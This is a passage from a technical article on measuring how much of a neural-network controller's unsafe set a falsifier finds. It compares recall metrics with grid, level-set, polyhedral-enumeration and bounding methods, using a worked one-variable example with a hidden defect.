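# Measuring how much of a learned controller's known unsafe set a falsifier finds

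## Searching for failures and counting what was missed

Falsification tests controlled systems, such as cars, aircraft and chemical reactors, in simulation. An algorithm called a falsifier runs the simulator repeatedly under different conditions, looking for a run in which the system breaks a safety requirement. Engineers increasingly apply falsification to learned controllers, which are control policies, usually neural networks, trained to map states or observations to actions. Falsification can show that a controller fails but not that it is safe, and a falsifier that has found some failures may have missed others. On small systems, engineers can compute all the failing conditions and count how many the falsifier missed. A search's recall is the share of the failing conditions that it found.

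### The closed loop and the safety requirement

A controller can only cause an accident through the system it steers, so tests run the two together in a closed loop, where each action changes the next input. *Mosaic* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2023) uses adaptive cruise control as an example. At each step, the controller receives the speed of the car ahead and the gap between the two cars, then chooses an acceleration. The car carries out the command, which changes the gap the controller receives at the next step. A late braking command therefore alters every later input and may lead to a collision many steps later.

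A safety requirement states that some bad event never happens during a run. Engineers usually write it in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how measured quantities change over time, so that a program can check every run. One requirement in Xie and colleagues' paper is that the car's speed stay at or below 60 km/h for 30 seconds, a period called the horizon. A car that first exceeds the limit at second 31 passes, so whether a run counts as a failure depends on the horizon.

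### What a falsifier can vary

Some falsifiers vary only the initial state. In a standard benchmark based on the F-16 fighter, the falsifier searches over three numbers, the aircraft's initial roll, pitch and yaw, and checks whether an automatic system keeps the aircraft from hitting the ground over the next 15 seconds. Other falsifiers vary scenario parameters, which stay fixed throughout a run, such as the engine speed in a benchmark for fuel control.

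The largest spaces consist of disturbance sequences, which list the outside influences applied at each step. In a benchmark with five cars in a row, the falsifier chooses new throttle and brake values for the first car every five seconds for 100 seconds, and the other four cars react. Each run therefore depends on 40 numbers. If each number could take only three values, there would still be 3^40 sequences, about 12 billion billion.

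Whichever space the falsifier searches, the unsafe set is the collection of all conditions in it that lead to failure within the horizon. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, write a run as s = f(x), where x is the disturbance sequence, f the simulator and s the resulting series of states. With ψ for the requirement, the unsafe set is

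U = {x : f(x) violates ψ}.

Falsification means finding any one member of U. Corso and colleagues distinguish two related tasks: finding the most likely member of U under a probability model of the disturbances, and estimating the total probability of U. None of these three tasks measures how much of U a search has found.

### The main kinds of search

The simplest falsifier draws conditions at random and simulates each one. It works with any simulator but doesn't use the results of earlier runs. If one condition in a thousand fails, finding the first failure takes a thousand runs on average.

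Most other methods need some sign of which safe runs came close to failing. The usual one is a robustness score, which is positive when a run satisfies the requirement, negative when it breaks it, and close to zero after a narrow escape. For the speed limit above, it is the smallest margin over the horizon:

ρ = min over t in [0, 30] of (60 − v(t)).

If the limit is 60 km/h, a run that peaks at 55 km/h scores 5 and one that peaks at 62 km/h scores −2. An optimiser searches for the conditions with the lowest score. Simulated annealing, for example, takes random steps through the space of conditions and sometimes accepts a worse score to avoid getting stuck. CMA-ES, an evolutionary method, draws a batch of candidates and shifts the next batch towards the best of them.

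An optimiser that minimises the score can get stuck in a local minimum that is still safe, while the failures lie elsewhere. The score can also hide changes in one margin when another is much larger. For example, two aircraft may be required never to be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. The score at each moment is the larger of the two margins. If the aircraft are 3,000 feet apart horizontally, the score is 2,500 whether they are 150 feet or 1,000 feet apart vertically, so bringing them closer vertically doesn't lower it. The tool ForeSee addresses this scale problem by using a tree search to choose parts of the requirement to score separately.

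A surrogate model is a fast approximation of the system, fitted to earlier runs. The falsifier searches the surrogate, tries the most promising candidates in the real simulator, and refits the surrogate when its predictions are wrong. This suits systems where a single simulation takes hours. Part-X, one such method, fits statistical models that estimate the uncertainty of each prediction, and divides the search space into smaller and smaller boxes to enclose the failing conditions.

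Tree search and reinforcement learning can build a disturbance sequence one step at a time. Tree search keeps partial sequences and extends the promising ones. Reinforcement learning trains a second policy, an adversary that observes the simulation, picks the next disturbance and is rewarded for driving the system towards failure. Adaptive stress testing, which looks for likely sequences that end in failure, uses both techniques. GLLMPro, a newer kind of tool, gives a large language model the requirement and the scores of past runs, then simulates the inputs the model generates.

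### How researchers score falsifiers

The best-known comparison is the falsification category of ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition among research tools. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current rules. Each tool tries to falsify each requirement ten times, because most of the algorithms are randomised, and each trial may use up to 1,500 simulations. A search typically stops at its first failure. The organisers report the number of trials that found a failing input, called the falsification rate, and, for those trials only, the mean and median number of simulations needed.

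The numbers in the rules have changed over the years, but the score has kept the same form. In the *ARCH-COMP 2019 Category Report* (Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues, 2019), each tool had 50 trials of at most 300 simulations. The *ARCH-COMP 2023 Category Report* (Menghi, Arcaini and colleagues, 2023) set the limit at 1,500 simulations to compare the tools more accurately on difficult benchmarks.

Xie and colleagues score their searches in the same way on learned controllers. They took nine neural-network controllers for cruise control, engine fuel and a chemical reactor, and ran four search methods 30 times on each of 16 problems. In one problem, a cruise controller trained by reinforcement learning had to keep a safe distance from the car ahead. Random sampling and Breach, an established optimisation tool, each found no failures in 30 runs, so their results alone gave no sign that this controller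 could fail. Their own method, Mosaic, found a failure in 4 of 30 runs, and a variant of Mosaic that explores at random found one in 9 of 30.

A steam condenser controlled by a recurrent neural network is a starker example. In 2026, no tool that attempted this benchmark falsified its requirement. In 2019, with the same requirement and the same range of input values, S-TaLiRo falsified it in all 50 trials, after 62 simulations on average, using a local search based on optimal control. The two results do not contradict each other, because the tools did not all search the same shapes of input signal, but they show that failure by every tool is weak evidence that a controller meets its requirement.

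A perfect score is hardly more informative, because a falsifier can get one whether the failing inputs make up a tiny fraction of the input space or nearly all of it. Two of the competition's requirements concern a conventional automatic transmission. AT1 requires the car's speed to stay below 120 for 20 seconds, and AT53 requires the gearbox to stay in third gear for 2.5 seconds after entering it. With the input format fixed, Part-X falsified both in all ten trials. It also estimates what share of the input space fails, and its 95% confidence bounds put that share below 0.06% for AT1 and between 84% and 100% for AT53. Consistent with this, random sampling never falsified AT1 in ten trials and needed 1.5 simulations on average to falsify AT53.

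These bounds are statistical estimates, and some are wrong. For AT52, the matching requirement on second gear, Part-X set both bounds to zero even though it found a failure in all ten trials. Random sampling took 74 simulations on average to falsify that requirement, which suggests that a little over 1% of the space fails.

The second score, the number of simulations to a first failure, doesn't measure how much of the unsafe set was found either. Under random sampling, it does give some indication of the set's size, as with AT52. But a guided search steers toward failures, so its count depends as much on the quality of the guidance as on the size of the set. The score is also misleading when it leaves out unsuccessful trials. On one of Xie and colleagues' reactor controllers, Breach looks about twice as fast as the Mosaic variant, with 31 simulations against an average of 60, but Breach succeeded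 only once in 30 runs, while the Mosaic variant succeeded 12 times.

Both scores have a more basic limit because each search stops at its first failure, so a successful trial yields only one failing condition. Ten successes give at most ten such conditions, and neither score shows whether they lie in separate regions of the unsafe set or all in one.

The scoring is reasonable, because one counterexample is enough to refute a claim of safety and gives an engineer something to debug. It becomes a problem when the engineer repairs that one failure and assumes the rest of the space is safe. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, class falsification among the methods that give weaker guarantees than formal verification, which tries to prove that a system meets its specification. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems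 with Foundation Models* (2026) makes a similar point about automatic test generation, which provides little assurance without an argument that the tests were adequate. Some algorithms look for more than one failure. Menghi and colleagues mention two algorithms from the same toolbox, OGAN for finding a single failure and WOGAN for finding several different ones. The toolbox's developers entered OGAN, which fits the competition's scoring.

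### Recall, failure rate and coverage

An invented example illustrates recall. Suppose a test of a cruise controller varies only the starting gap to the car ahead and the speed at which that gap is closing. With 100 values for each, there are 10,000 initial states, few enough to simulate them all. Suppose 200 of them end in a collision within 30 seconds. Of these, 180 form one region, where the gap is short and closing fast. The other 20 form an island, a small isolated region where the network brakes late. The 200 states are the reference set, the computed version of the unsafe set used to score a search.

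Suppose an optimiser has a budget of 400 simulations and continues after its first failure. It follows the robustness score into the large region and never reaches the island. Of its runs, 160, each from a different state, end in a collision. Its recall is 160/200, or 80%. Its failure rate, the share of its simulations that end in failure, is 160/400, or 40%. ARCH-COMP's falsification rate is a different quantity, because it counts trials.

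Random sampling with the same budget and no repeated states would find eight collisions on average, for a failure rate of 2% and a recall of 4%. It would still have about a 56% chance of hitting the island at least once, since the chance of missing all 20 of its states is roughly 0.96^20. A search with lower total recall can therefore be more likely to find the unexpected failure, so total recall needs a breakdown by region.

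A search can have a high failure rate and low recall. For example, a search that simulated one failing state 400 times would have a failure rate of 100% and a recall of 0.5%. Failure rate is the share of simulations that ended in failure, and anyone can compute it without knowing the unsafe set.

Coverage of the whole input space differs from recall. In the example, both searches tried 4% of the grid, but one had twenty times the recall of the other. Corso and colleagues describe two finer measures of coverage. Dispersion is the radius of the largest ball in the space that contains no test, and star discrepancy compares the share of tests in each part of the space with that part's share of the volume. These measures are useful when nobody can compute the unsafe set, because they show where a search has not looked. However, they treat safe and unsafe conditions alike, and even very evenly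 spread tests can miss an unsafe island between them.

Recall requires more than either of the other two. Real gaps and speeds vary continuously, so the unsafe set has infinitely many members and any finite number of runs finds a negligible share of them. Measuring recall therefore requires a rule for how much of the surrounding region each discovered failure counts for. It also requires a denominator, the size of the whole unsafe set, which took 10,000 simulations to determine in the example. With a third starting condition, also divided into 100 steps, the same exhaustive check would take a million simulations. For the 40 numbers of the five-car benchmark, it would take 100^40.

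## Computing the true unsafe set

An engineer can compute the unsafe set of a small system by simulating from every point of a grid, working backwards from the forbidden states on a similar grid, or splitting the neural network into its linear pieces and solving each one. These methods require very different amounts of computation, and "exact" means something different for each.

These methods all compute a set of initial states. They can also handle a scenario parameter if the engineer adds it as a state variable that never changes. Without disturbances, the initial state determines the whole run, so the unsafe set is the backward reachable tube, the set of all states from which the closed loop enters a forbidden state within the horizon.

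### An example with a hidden defect

A system with one state variable is enough to compare the methods and small enough to check by hand. At each step, the state x changes to

x⁺ = 1.5x + u, where u = −clip(x, −1, 1) + s(x).

With u at zero, x would grow by half at every step. The clip function returns x itself between −1 and 1 and the nearer limit outside that range, so the controller pushes x back towards zero with a strength of at most 1. The term s is a defect that is zero except between x = 0.51 and x = 0.53, where it rises linearly to 3 at x = 0.52 and then falls back to zero. A run starts with x anywhere between −3 and 3 and fails if |x| exceeds 3 within five steps. This controller is a hand-written illustration, but a neural network with five hidden neurons can reproduce it exactly.

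Without the defect, the next state is 0.5x when x is between −1 and 1, which shrinks the state towards zero, and 1.5x − 1 when x is above 1, which leaves x = 2 unchanged and multiplies the distance from 2 by 1.5. A run that starts above 2 therefore fails within five steps if its initial distance from 2 exceeds 1/1.5⁵, or about 0.132. The same holds on the negative side, so the unsafe set is |x₀| > 2.132, about 29% of the range.

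The defect adds failures in the middle of the safe part. From x = 0.52, the next state is 0.26 + 3 = 3.26, an immediate failure.

### Simulating from every grid point

The most direct method is the exhaustive check from the 10,000-state cruise-control example, which runs a full simulation from every grid point and labels the point safe or unsafe. It then applies each label to the small cell around its point and groups neighbouring unsafe cells into regions.

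With 121 points, the spacing in the example is 0.05. The 36 points at or beyond ±2.15 fail. All the others are safe, including 0.50 and 0.55, which lie on either side of the defect. The resulting reference set therefore has one region at each end and omits the defect. A falsifier that found both end regions would score 100% recall against this set, and also finding the failure at 0.52 would not raise its recall.

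A grid can miss any region thinner than its spacing. If the grid's position is independent of the island's, the chance that some point lands in an island of width w is w/h, where h is the spacing. The island around 0.52 is 0.0071 wide, which gives a chance of about 14%. With several state variables, the grid can miss a region that is thin in only one direction. A flat sheet of failures parallel to the grid can extend across the whole space and still lie between two layers of points.

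A finer grid would help, but it steeply increases the computation required. With G points per variable, d variables and runs of H steps, the method needs up to G^d × H calls to the controller. Making the spacing ten times finer multiplies this maximum by ten with one variable and by a thousand with three.

To make a claim about the states between grid points, an engineer must also know how sharply the closed loop can change there. In the example, the next state changes by at most 300.5 per unit of x, the slope on the steeper side of the spike. From 0.50 the next state is 0.25, which leaves a margin of 2.75, so no state within 2.75/300.5 = 0.009 of that point can fail in one step. A similar calculation covers a strip of the same width around 0.55. The states between about 0.509 and 0.541 remain unchecked, and the defect lies among them. Over five steps the slope bounds multiply, and the strip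 around each point becomes far too narrow to be useful.

Another way to close the gaps is to change the controller so that its command is constant within each cell. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) does this for a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, in which 45 neural networks replace a large table of turn commands. The method rounds the aircraft's relative position, heading and speeds before the network receives them, so one call to the network gives the command for a whole cell.

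The analysis works backwards from the collisions. It rounds positions to 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees, which divides the collisions into 1,267,200 starting sets. For a fixed turn command, the motion over one second is linear, so the algorithm can compute exactly which states lead into a given set one second later. It keeps only the rounding cells in which the network would have issued that command, and repeats the step until no earlier states remain or the aircraft are so far apart that the system would not yet have been active. The algorithm found failures within a minute, and these still ended in collisions when Bak and Tran replayed them on the original networks without rounding.

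The same paper shows how much random simulation can miss in this system. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters between aircraft at the same altitude, which produced an average of 17 collisions per batch. The system's own aircraft flew no faster than 452 feet per second in any of those collisions, but the backward analysis found a collision at 882 feet per second.

The backward computation is exact only for the rounded system. When Bak and Tran restricted the controlled aircraft's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and used finer rounding, the algorithm checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes and proved the rounded system safe. They point out that such a proof does not apply to the original system. In the one-dimensional example, a controller that received x rounded to the nearest 0.05 would never receive a value between 0.51 and 0.53. An exact analysis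 would correctly find no islands in the rounded system, but the original controller would still fail at 0.52.

### Solving backwards with level sets

Simulating a full run from every point repeats a lot of work, because runs from different starting points pass through almost the same states. Level-set methods avoid this repetition by computing one function over the whole state space. Let l(x) be the margin between a state and the forbidden set, positive outside the set and negative inside it. In the example, l(x) = 3 − |x|. The value function Vₖ(x) is the smallest margin a run from x reaches over the next k steps. This is the run's robustness score for the requirement to stay out of the forbidden set.

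The value function follows a short recursion:

V₀(x) = l(x)

Vₖ(x) = min{ l(x), Vₖ₋₁(x⁺) }

The smallest margin over k steps, Vₖ, is the smaller of the current margin and the smallest margin over the k − 1 steps that start from the next state. For example, the state x = 2.5 has a margin of 0.5, and its next state is 2.75. That state has a margin of 0.25 and leads to 3.125, where the margin is −0.125. So V₁(2.75) and V₂(2.5) are both −0.125, and a run from 2.5 fails within two steps. Once the recursion has covered the whole horizon, the unsafe set consists of the states whose value is below zero. The method takes its name from the boundary, the level set V = 0.

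For systems that move continuously, the recursion becomes a differential equation. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, use the form

min{ ∂V/∂t + ∇V · f(x, π(x)), l(x) − V } = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x).

Here π is the controller, f(x, π(x)) is the velocity of the state under that controller, and T is the end of the horizon. The first term keeps the value constant along a run, and the second stops it from exceeding the current margin. A solver begins with the known values at time T and works backward to the start of the horizon.

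The level-set method makes fewer controller calls because the recursion needs only the next state from each grid point, or the velocity in the continuous case, and one call supplies that. The solver stores the result and reuses it in every round. When the next state falls between grid points, the solver interpolates between values it has already computed. A simulation instead needs a new call at each state it reaches, such as 2.225 and then 2.3375 in a run from 2.15. In the example, the level-set method makes 121 calls, while five-step runs from every point could take up to 605.

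The difference matters most when each call is slow. Chakraborty and Bansal analysed a wheeled robot that steers through an office by camera, so each call involves rendering an image and running a large neural network. The robot has five state variables, and the grid had about 24 million points. The computation took 6.5 days, six of which were spent on images and network calls. From a sample of ten runs at about 40 seconds each, they estimated that simulating from every point would take around 11,000 days. For a taxiing aircraft with three state variables and a grid of 101 points per variable, the computation took 6.5 hours, and they estimated that simulation would take 67.5 days. They say this estimate covers roughly 100,000 starting points, but at their stated six seconds per run, 67.5 days corresponds to about a million, which matches the size of the grid.

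Level sets can also locate the edge of a large region more precisely than safe and unsafe labels can. On the 121-point grid, the labels change between 2.10 and 2.15. The value function is 0.241 at 2.10 and −0.139 at 2.15, and linear interpolation puts the zero crossing at 2.1317, which is the exact boundary. The interpolation is exact here only because the value function is linear between those points. With a curved function, it leaves some error.

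None of this helps with the defect, because the solver calls the controller at 0.50 and 0.55 but never between them, so the spike doesn't affect the value function. Making one call per grid point keeps computation low, but a full simulation might pass through the defect at a later step, whereas the level-set computation replaces those later steps with interpolated values.

The grid also limits the number of variables. To cover three times of day and two kinds of cloud conditions in a single analysis of the taxiing aircraft, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, replaced the grid with a neural network trained to approximate the value function, which scales to more variables. A learned value function is harder to use as a reference for measuring recall because its errors no longer depend on a known spacing,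 and a network fitted to samples can smooth over a narrow island without leaving any sign of it.

### Enumerating the linear pieces of a network

For some neural networks, the unsafe set can be calculated without a grid of states. Many controllers use ReLU neurons, which output max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the neuron's inputs plus a constant. A neuron is on when z is positive and off otherwise. For a fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the network is an affine function y = Cx + d, a linear map plus a constant. The states that share a pattern form a polyhedron, a shape with flat faces, because each neuron contributes one linear inequality. The network therefore divides its input space into polyhedra and applies one affine function in each.

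An early method, from Xiang, Tran and colleagues' *Reachable Set Estimation and Safety Verification for Piecewise Linear Systems* (2018), used this structure one layer at a time. It propagated sets of states through each layer and then through the controlled system. A layer of n neurons has 2ⁿ possible patterns, and the algorithm goes through them one by one. For a layer of 20 neurons, that is about a million cases, most of them empty.

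Vincent and Schwager (2022), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, visit only the patterns that occur. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It runs the network on one state and records which neurons are on.
2. It writes down the inequality from each neuron and uses linear programming to discard the redundant ones. The inequalities that remain are the faces of the polyhedron.
3. It crosses each face by switching the neurons responsible for it, which gives the pattern of the neighbouring polyhedron.
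4. It repeats the process from each new polyhedron until there are no unvisited neighbours.

Every polyhedron connects to the others through shared faces, so the algorithm reaches all of them.

The preimage, which is the set of states that lead into a forbidden set in one step, is then a matter of substitution. Suppose the network represents the closed loop, so that y is the next state, and the forbidden set is {y : Ay ≤ b}. Within a polyhedron P, the states that enter it are

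{x in P : ACx ≤ b − Ad}.

The union of these sets over all polyhedra is the full preimage. For a longer horizon, the algorithm either repeats the calculation on its own result or joins several copies of the network end to end into one larger network. The unsafe set is the union of the preimages for every number of steps up to the horizon and any starting states that are already forbidden.

The closed loop in the example has six pieces, with breaks at −1, 0.51, 0.52, 0.53 and 1. On the rising side of the spike the next state is 300.5x − 153, and on the falling side it is 159 − 299.5x. The next state exceeds 3, and the run fails in one step, when x is between 0.5191 and 0.5209. A run with four steps left also fails from any state above 2 + 1/1.5⁴ = 2.1975. The whole island is the set of states near the spike whose next state exceeds 2.1975, which runs from 0.5165 to 0.5235.

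Other islands come from states that reach the spike later. The state 1.013 leads to 0.52 in one step, 1.342 leads to 1.013, and so on. Each extra step leaves less time for the run to diverge after the spike, so the run has to hit the spike closer to its peak. The closed loop also stretches distances by a factor of 1.5 on each of these steps, so the islands get narrower with each step back from the spike.

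| Centre of the island | Steps before the run reaches the spike | Width |
|---|---|---|
| 0.520 | 0 | 0.0071 |
| 1.013 | 1 | 0.0043 |
| 1.342 | 2 | 0.0024 |
| 1.561 | 3 | 0.0012 |
| 1.708 | 4 | 0.0003 |

The five islands have a total width of about 0.0153, which is 0.9% of the unsafe set. The unsafe set also includes slivers of states on the sides of the spike that land in the islands, because the sides send states to every value between about 0.26 and 3.26. The sides stretch distances about 300 times, so each sliver is at most about 0.00002 wide.

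A grid can miss whole parts of the unsafe set and still give nearly the right total width, so checking only the total can be misleading. The 121-point grid misses all five islands and every sliver. Yet if each unsafe point stands for its cell, the grid gives a total width of 1.75, within about 0.1% of the true 1.752. This happens because the grid places the edges of the two large regions slightly too far in, which adds almost exactly the width lost by missing the islands.

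A grid of 151 points instead overestimates the width of the first island. One of its points falls exactly on 0.52, so it detects the island, but it gives a width of 0.04, more than five times the true value. A grid would need about 17,500 points to guarantee hitting all five islands, and roughly 280,000 to guarantee hitting even the widest sliver. The exact calculation needs six linear functions and five rounds of substitution.

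The number of pieces grows quickly in larger problems. Vincent and Schwager trained a network with two layers of 20 neurons to imitate a standard two-variable oscillator. One step of the network had 248 pieces, and ten steps joined together had 33,946. Their largest case, a taxiing aircraft steered by camera, also had two state variables. Enumerating its 93,298 pieces took 44 hours.

The oscillator calculation dropped from 16 minutes to one minute because the network turned out to be a homeomorphism, a continuous map that sends different states to different next states and has a continuous inverse. For such a map, the preimage of a connected set is connected, so the algorithm can start from one piece of the preimage and follow its neighbours. The shortcut doesn't apply to the spike example, where 0.5195 and 2.733 both lead to a state of about 3.1. Distant states with the same next state also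 create the islands, which a method that followed only connected neighbours from the large region would never reach.

The result is exact for the piecewise-linear model, apart from rounding error. If the controlled system is itself piecewise linear, as in the example, the result is also exact for the system. Otherwise, a piecewise-linear model has to replace the real dynamics. In the taxiing case, Vincent and Schwager trained one network to predict what the camera would show and another to predict how the aircraft would move, then combined both with the controller. Their polyhedra are exact for the combined network but only approximate for the simulated aircraft. An island in the reference set may come from an error in the learned dynamics, so an engineer should replay a state from each island in the simulator before concluding that a falsifier missed it.

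Vincent and Schwager's algorithm produces its answer one polyhedron at a time, so a user can stop it early and keep the polyhedra found so far. These can be enough to find a single failure, but computing recall requires the complete set. A partial enumeration gives only a lower bound on the set's size.

More recently, *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) extends exact computation of backward sets to recurrent ReLU networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next. The method represents each set with continuous and on-off variables. Computation time depends on the number of on-off variables, so the user can limit that number to make the method faster. The method then approximates the neurons that exceed the limit, and the sets are no longer exact.

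### Listing every counterexample in a collision-avoidance network

The piecewise-linear methods require the safety condition to be linear too, but conditions on moving vehicles usually aren't. A car's stopping distance, for example, depends on the square of its speed. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) lists all the counterexamples for nonlinear conditions.

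The computation starts with a control envelope, a rule proved safe in advance that states which actions are acceptable in each state. For cruise control, an envelope might always allow full braking but allow acceleration only when the gap to the car ahead is large enough. If a network always chooses an action inside the envelope, the closed loop stays safe indefinitely, and no simulation is needed to show this. The remaining task is to find every state in which the network chooses an action outside the envelope.

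Their tool first replaces the curved conditions with linear approximations wide enough to include every real violation. An existing network verifier then lists all the linear pieces of the network on which a violation looks possible. On each piece the network is a single affine function, so an exact solver can check the original curved condition there and discard false alarms. For their aircraft benchmark, a simple expansion of the conditions could produce up to 39 trillion separate queries, while the tool's way of dividing the problem produced about 19,000.

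The benchmark is a set of networks that advise a pilot to climb or descend, each with six layers of 45 neurons. The system's previous advice determines which network it uses next. Teuber and colleagues analysed eight of these networks for an intruder in level flight, over the full range of heights, climb rates and times to collision. Two were safe, although for one of them the linear approximation had produced false alarms that only the exact check removed. The other six each had between 5,259 and 49,428 counterexample pieces, which took 3.7 to 5.5 hours per network to list.

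Finding one failure took much less time than finding them all. For the network with the most pieces, the first counterexample took 0.04 hours (about two and a half minutes) and the full list took 5.45 hours. This is roughly how much more effort it takes to measure recall than to falsify a requirement once. The gap was smaller for networks with fewer failures. In one case, the first counterexample took 1.39 hours and the full list took 3.66.

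The list is complete and exact for violations of the envelope, but a violation may not lead to a collision, because the network issues new advice as the encounter continues and may still recover. In one case, though, the network reversed its earlier advice to climb, and the aircraft came dangerously close six seconds later. To score a search for collisions against this list, one would first have to simulate from the pieces to see which ones lead to a collision. The number of pieces also differs from the number of separate regions, because one connected region can contain thousands of neighbouring pieces.

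In the worst case, the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of neurons and even faster with the number of inputs. The largest networks that Teuber and colleagues verified had 270 neurons.

### When only bounds are available

For many closed loops, these exact calculations are impractical. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) states that no scalable algorithm currently computes the backward set directly for a general system with a neural controller. Researchers instead compute an outer bound, which contains the whole unsafe set and may include safe states, and an inner bound, which contains only unsafe states but may miss some.

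Two such bounds still limit what the recall can be. Let D be the part of the unsafe set that a search found, I the inner bound and O the outer bound, and let vertical bars stand for size. The unsafe set is no larger than O, and it contains everything in I and everything in D. Therefore

|D| / |O| ≤ recall ≤ |D| / |I ∪ D|.

Suppose a verifier divides the range in the example into 120 cells of width 0.05 and decides for each cell whether all, some or none of its states fail. The cells in which every state fails form the inner bound, which runs from 2.15 outwards on each side and has a total width of 1.70. The outer bound consists of all cells that contain any failure. It covers everything from 2.10 outwards on each side, plus five isolated cells around the islands, for a total width of 2.05. If a search has found both end regions completely and none of the islands, D has a width of 1.737. The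 search's recall is then between 85% (1.737/2.05) and 100%, and the true value is 99.1%.

The outer bound is about sixteen times as large as the islands, but it always contains them. A grid with the same spacing showed no sign of a problem, while the outer bound marks five cells that remain unexplained after the search. An engineer can divide those cells further or run new simulations there.

Practical bounds are often much looser. Rober, Everett and How (2022) compute outer bounds for linear systems with neural controllers in *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops*. Their method replaces the network with linear upper and lower bounds on its output, then uses linear programming to find a box containing every state that could reach the target. To go back another step, it treats that box as the new target. Each box includes some states that don't belong, and the next box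 has to include everything that leads to them, so the excess accumulates.

On a two-variable system with a small trained controller, the box at the last backward step had about 23 times the area of the smallest possible box around the true set (an excess of 21.96 times). Even if a search had found every failing state at that step, this bound could guarantee a recall of only about 4%. An improved version requires each state to pass through all the later boxes on its way to the target. This reduced the excess to 2.74 times, which would raise the guaranteed recall to about 27%. The computation took 3.4 seconds, up from 1.3.

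A single box represents separate regions especially poorly. In the spike example, both ends of the range are unsafe, so the smallest interval that contains the unsafe set is the entire range from −3 to 3. Dividing the space and bounding each part separately avoids this but requires more calculations.

*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) computes both kinds of bound for nonlinear systems with up to six state variables, going back five steps. For the outer bound, it encloses the curved dynamics between flat surfaces, solves for a box, and then repeats the calculation inside that box, where the enclosure is tighter. For the inner bound, it searches for a large box in which every state provably reaches the target. One version shrinks the outer box until the proof succeeds. Another tests sample states and fits a box among those that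 reach the target, but it can fail when the true set has holes or an irregular shape. A third searches for the largest box that contains none of the samples that miss the target. Each version returns a single box, so the inner bound will usually lie within the largest region of the true set and miss any smaller, separate ones.

Disturbances widen the gap between the bounds. Akinwande and colleagues distinguish states that may reach a target, under at least one possible disturbance, from states that must reach it, under all of them. A falsifier that controls the disturbances needs to find only one that leads to failure, so its unsafe set consists of the "may" states. The paper's outer bounds cover those states, but its inner bounds cover the "must" states, because their main purpose is to prove that a system will reach its goal. Such an inner bound is still valid for measuring recall, since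 every state that must fail also may fail. Even if computed exactly, though, it omits every state from which only some disturbances cause failure.

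## Measures of how much of the unsafe set was found

A search returns isolated points, so its recall depends on the rule used to decide how much of the unsafe set each point covers. Different rules can rank the same two searches in opposite orders.

The spike example, the one-variable system with a defect near x = 0.52, is a convenient test because its exact unsafe set is known. Not counting slivers, the set's seven regions are two outer intervals, each 0.868 wide, and five islands with a total width of 0.0153. Suppose a dense search finds 36 failures, spaced 0.05 apart from 2.15 to 3 and from −2.15 to −3, but none in the islands. Suppose also that a sparse search finds seven failures, one in the middle of each region.

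### The share of reference points near a found failure

One rule is that a found failure covers everything within a distance r. If Z is the reference set and A the set of found failures, then

recall(r) = (number of z in Z with min over a in A of ‖z − a‖ ≤ r) / |Z|.

Nabhan, Schoenauer and colleagues (2019) used this measure in *Optimizing coverage of simulated driving scenarios for the autonomous vehicle*, which aimed to find as many failures as possible throughout the search space with few simulations. Their reference set consisted of the failing points on a grid, and r was a fixed threshold, according to *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?* (Sorokin, Safin and Nejati, 2024).

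A search scores higher when its failures are spread across the unsafe set, since a second failure close to the first adds little, but the score depends heavily on r. In the spike example, with a reference set fine enough to include every island, the two searches score as follows.

| r | Dense search | Sparse search |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 40% | 3% |
| 0.025 | 99.1% | 6.6% |
| 0.2 | 99.1% | 47% |
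| 0.44 | 99.1% | 100% |
| 1.64 | 100% | 100% |

At r = 0.01, the dense search's recall doesn't count the gaps between the failures it found. At r = 0.025, half the spacing between those failures, the search covers both outer intervals completely. Its volume recall is then 99.1%, the same as for any search that covers both intervals and misses every island. The sparse search overtakes it at r = 0.44, although the failures each search found are the same as at smaller radii.

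At r = 1.64, the dense search gets a perfect score because the failure it found at 2.15 is close enough to "cover" the island at 0.52. Most of the states between them are safe, and the two failures have different causes. The controller is too weak to recover from 2.15, while the defect causes the failure at 0.52. Letting a found failure cover only states in its own region prevents this, and the dense search then stays at 99.1% however large r becomes.

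The choice of r also affects how large the difference between two searches appears. In the cruise-control example, the optimiser had twenty times the recall of random sampling when each failure covered only itself (r = 0). If each failure also covers the eight neighbouring grid points, random sampling's eight failures can cover up to 72 failing states, or 36%. The optimiser never reached the island, so its recall can rise only from 80% to 90%, and the ratio could fall to 2.5.

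A radius that works for two variables may be too small for five. Suppose each variable runs from 0 to 1, a search has found 400 failures, and the radius r is 0.05. With two variables, the discs around the failures have a total area of 3.1, about three times that of the square, so they could cover it if they were spread out. With five variables, balls of the same radius fill less than 0.1% of the space even if none overlap. The variables also need a common scale, since otherwise a distance of 1 could mean a metre of gap or a metre per second of closing speed.

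To check whether r is too large, an engineer can simulate random conditions within r of the found failures. If many of these conditions are safe, the rule is counting unexplored regions as found.

### Coverage Inverted Distance

Coverage Inverted Distance (CID) avoids the cutoff by averaging the distance from each reference point to the nearest found failure:

CID = (1/|Z|) × sum over z in Z of (min over a in A of ‖z − a‖).

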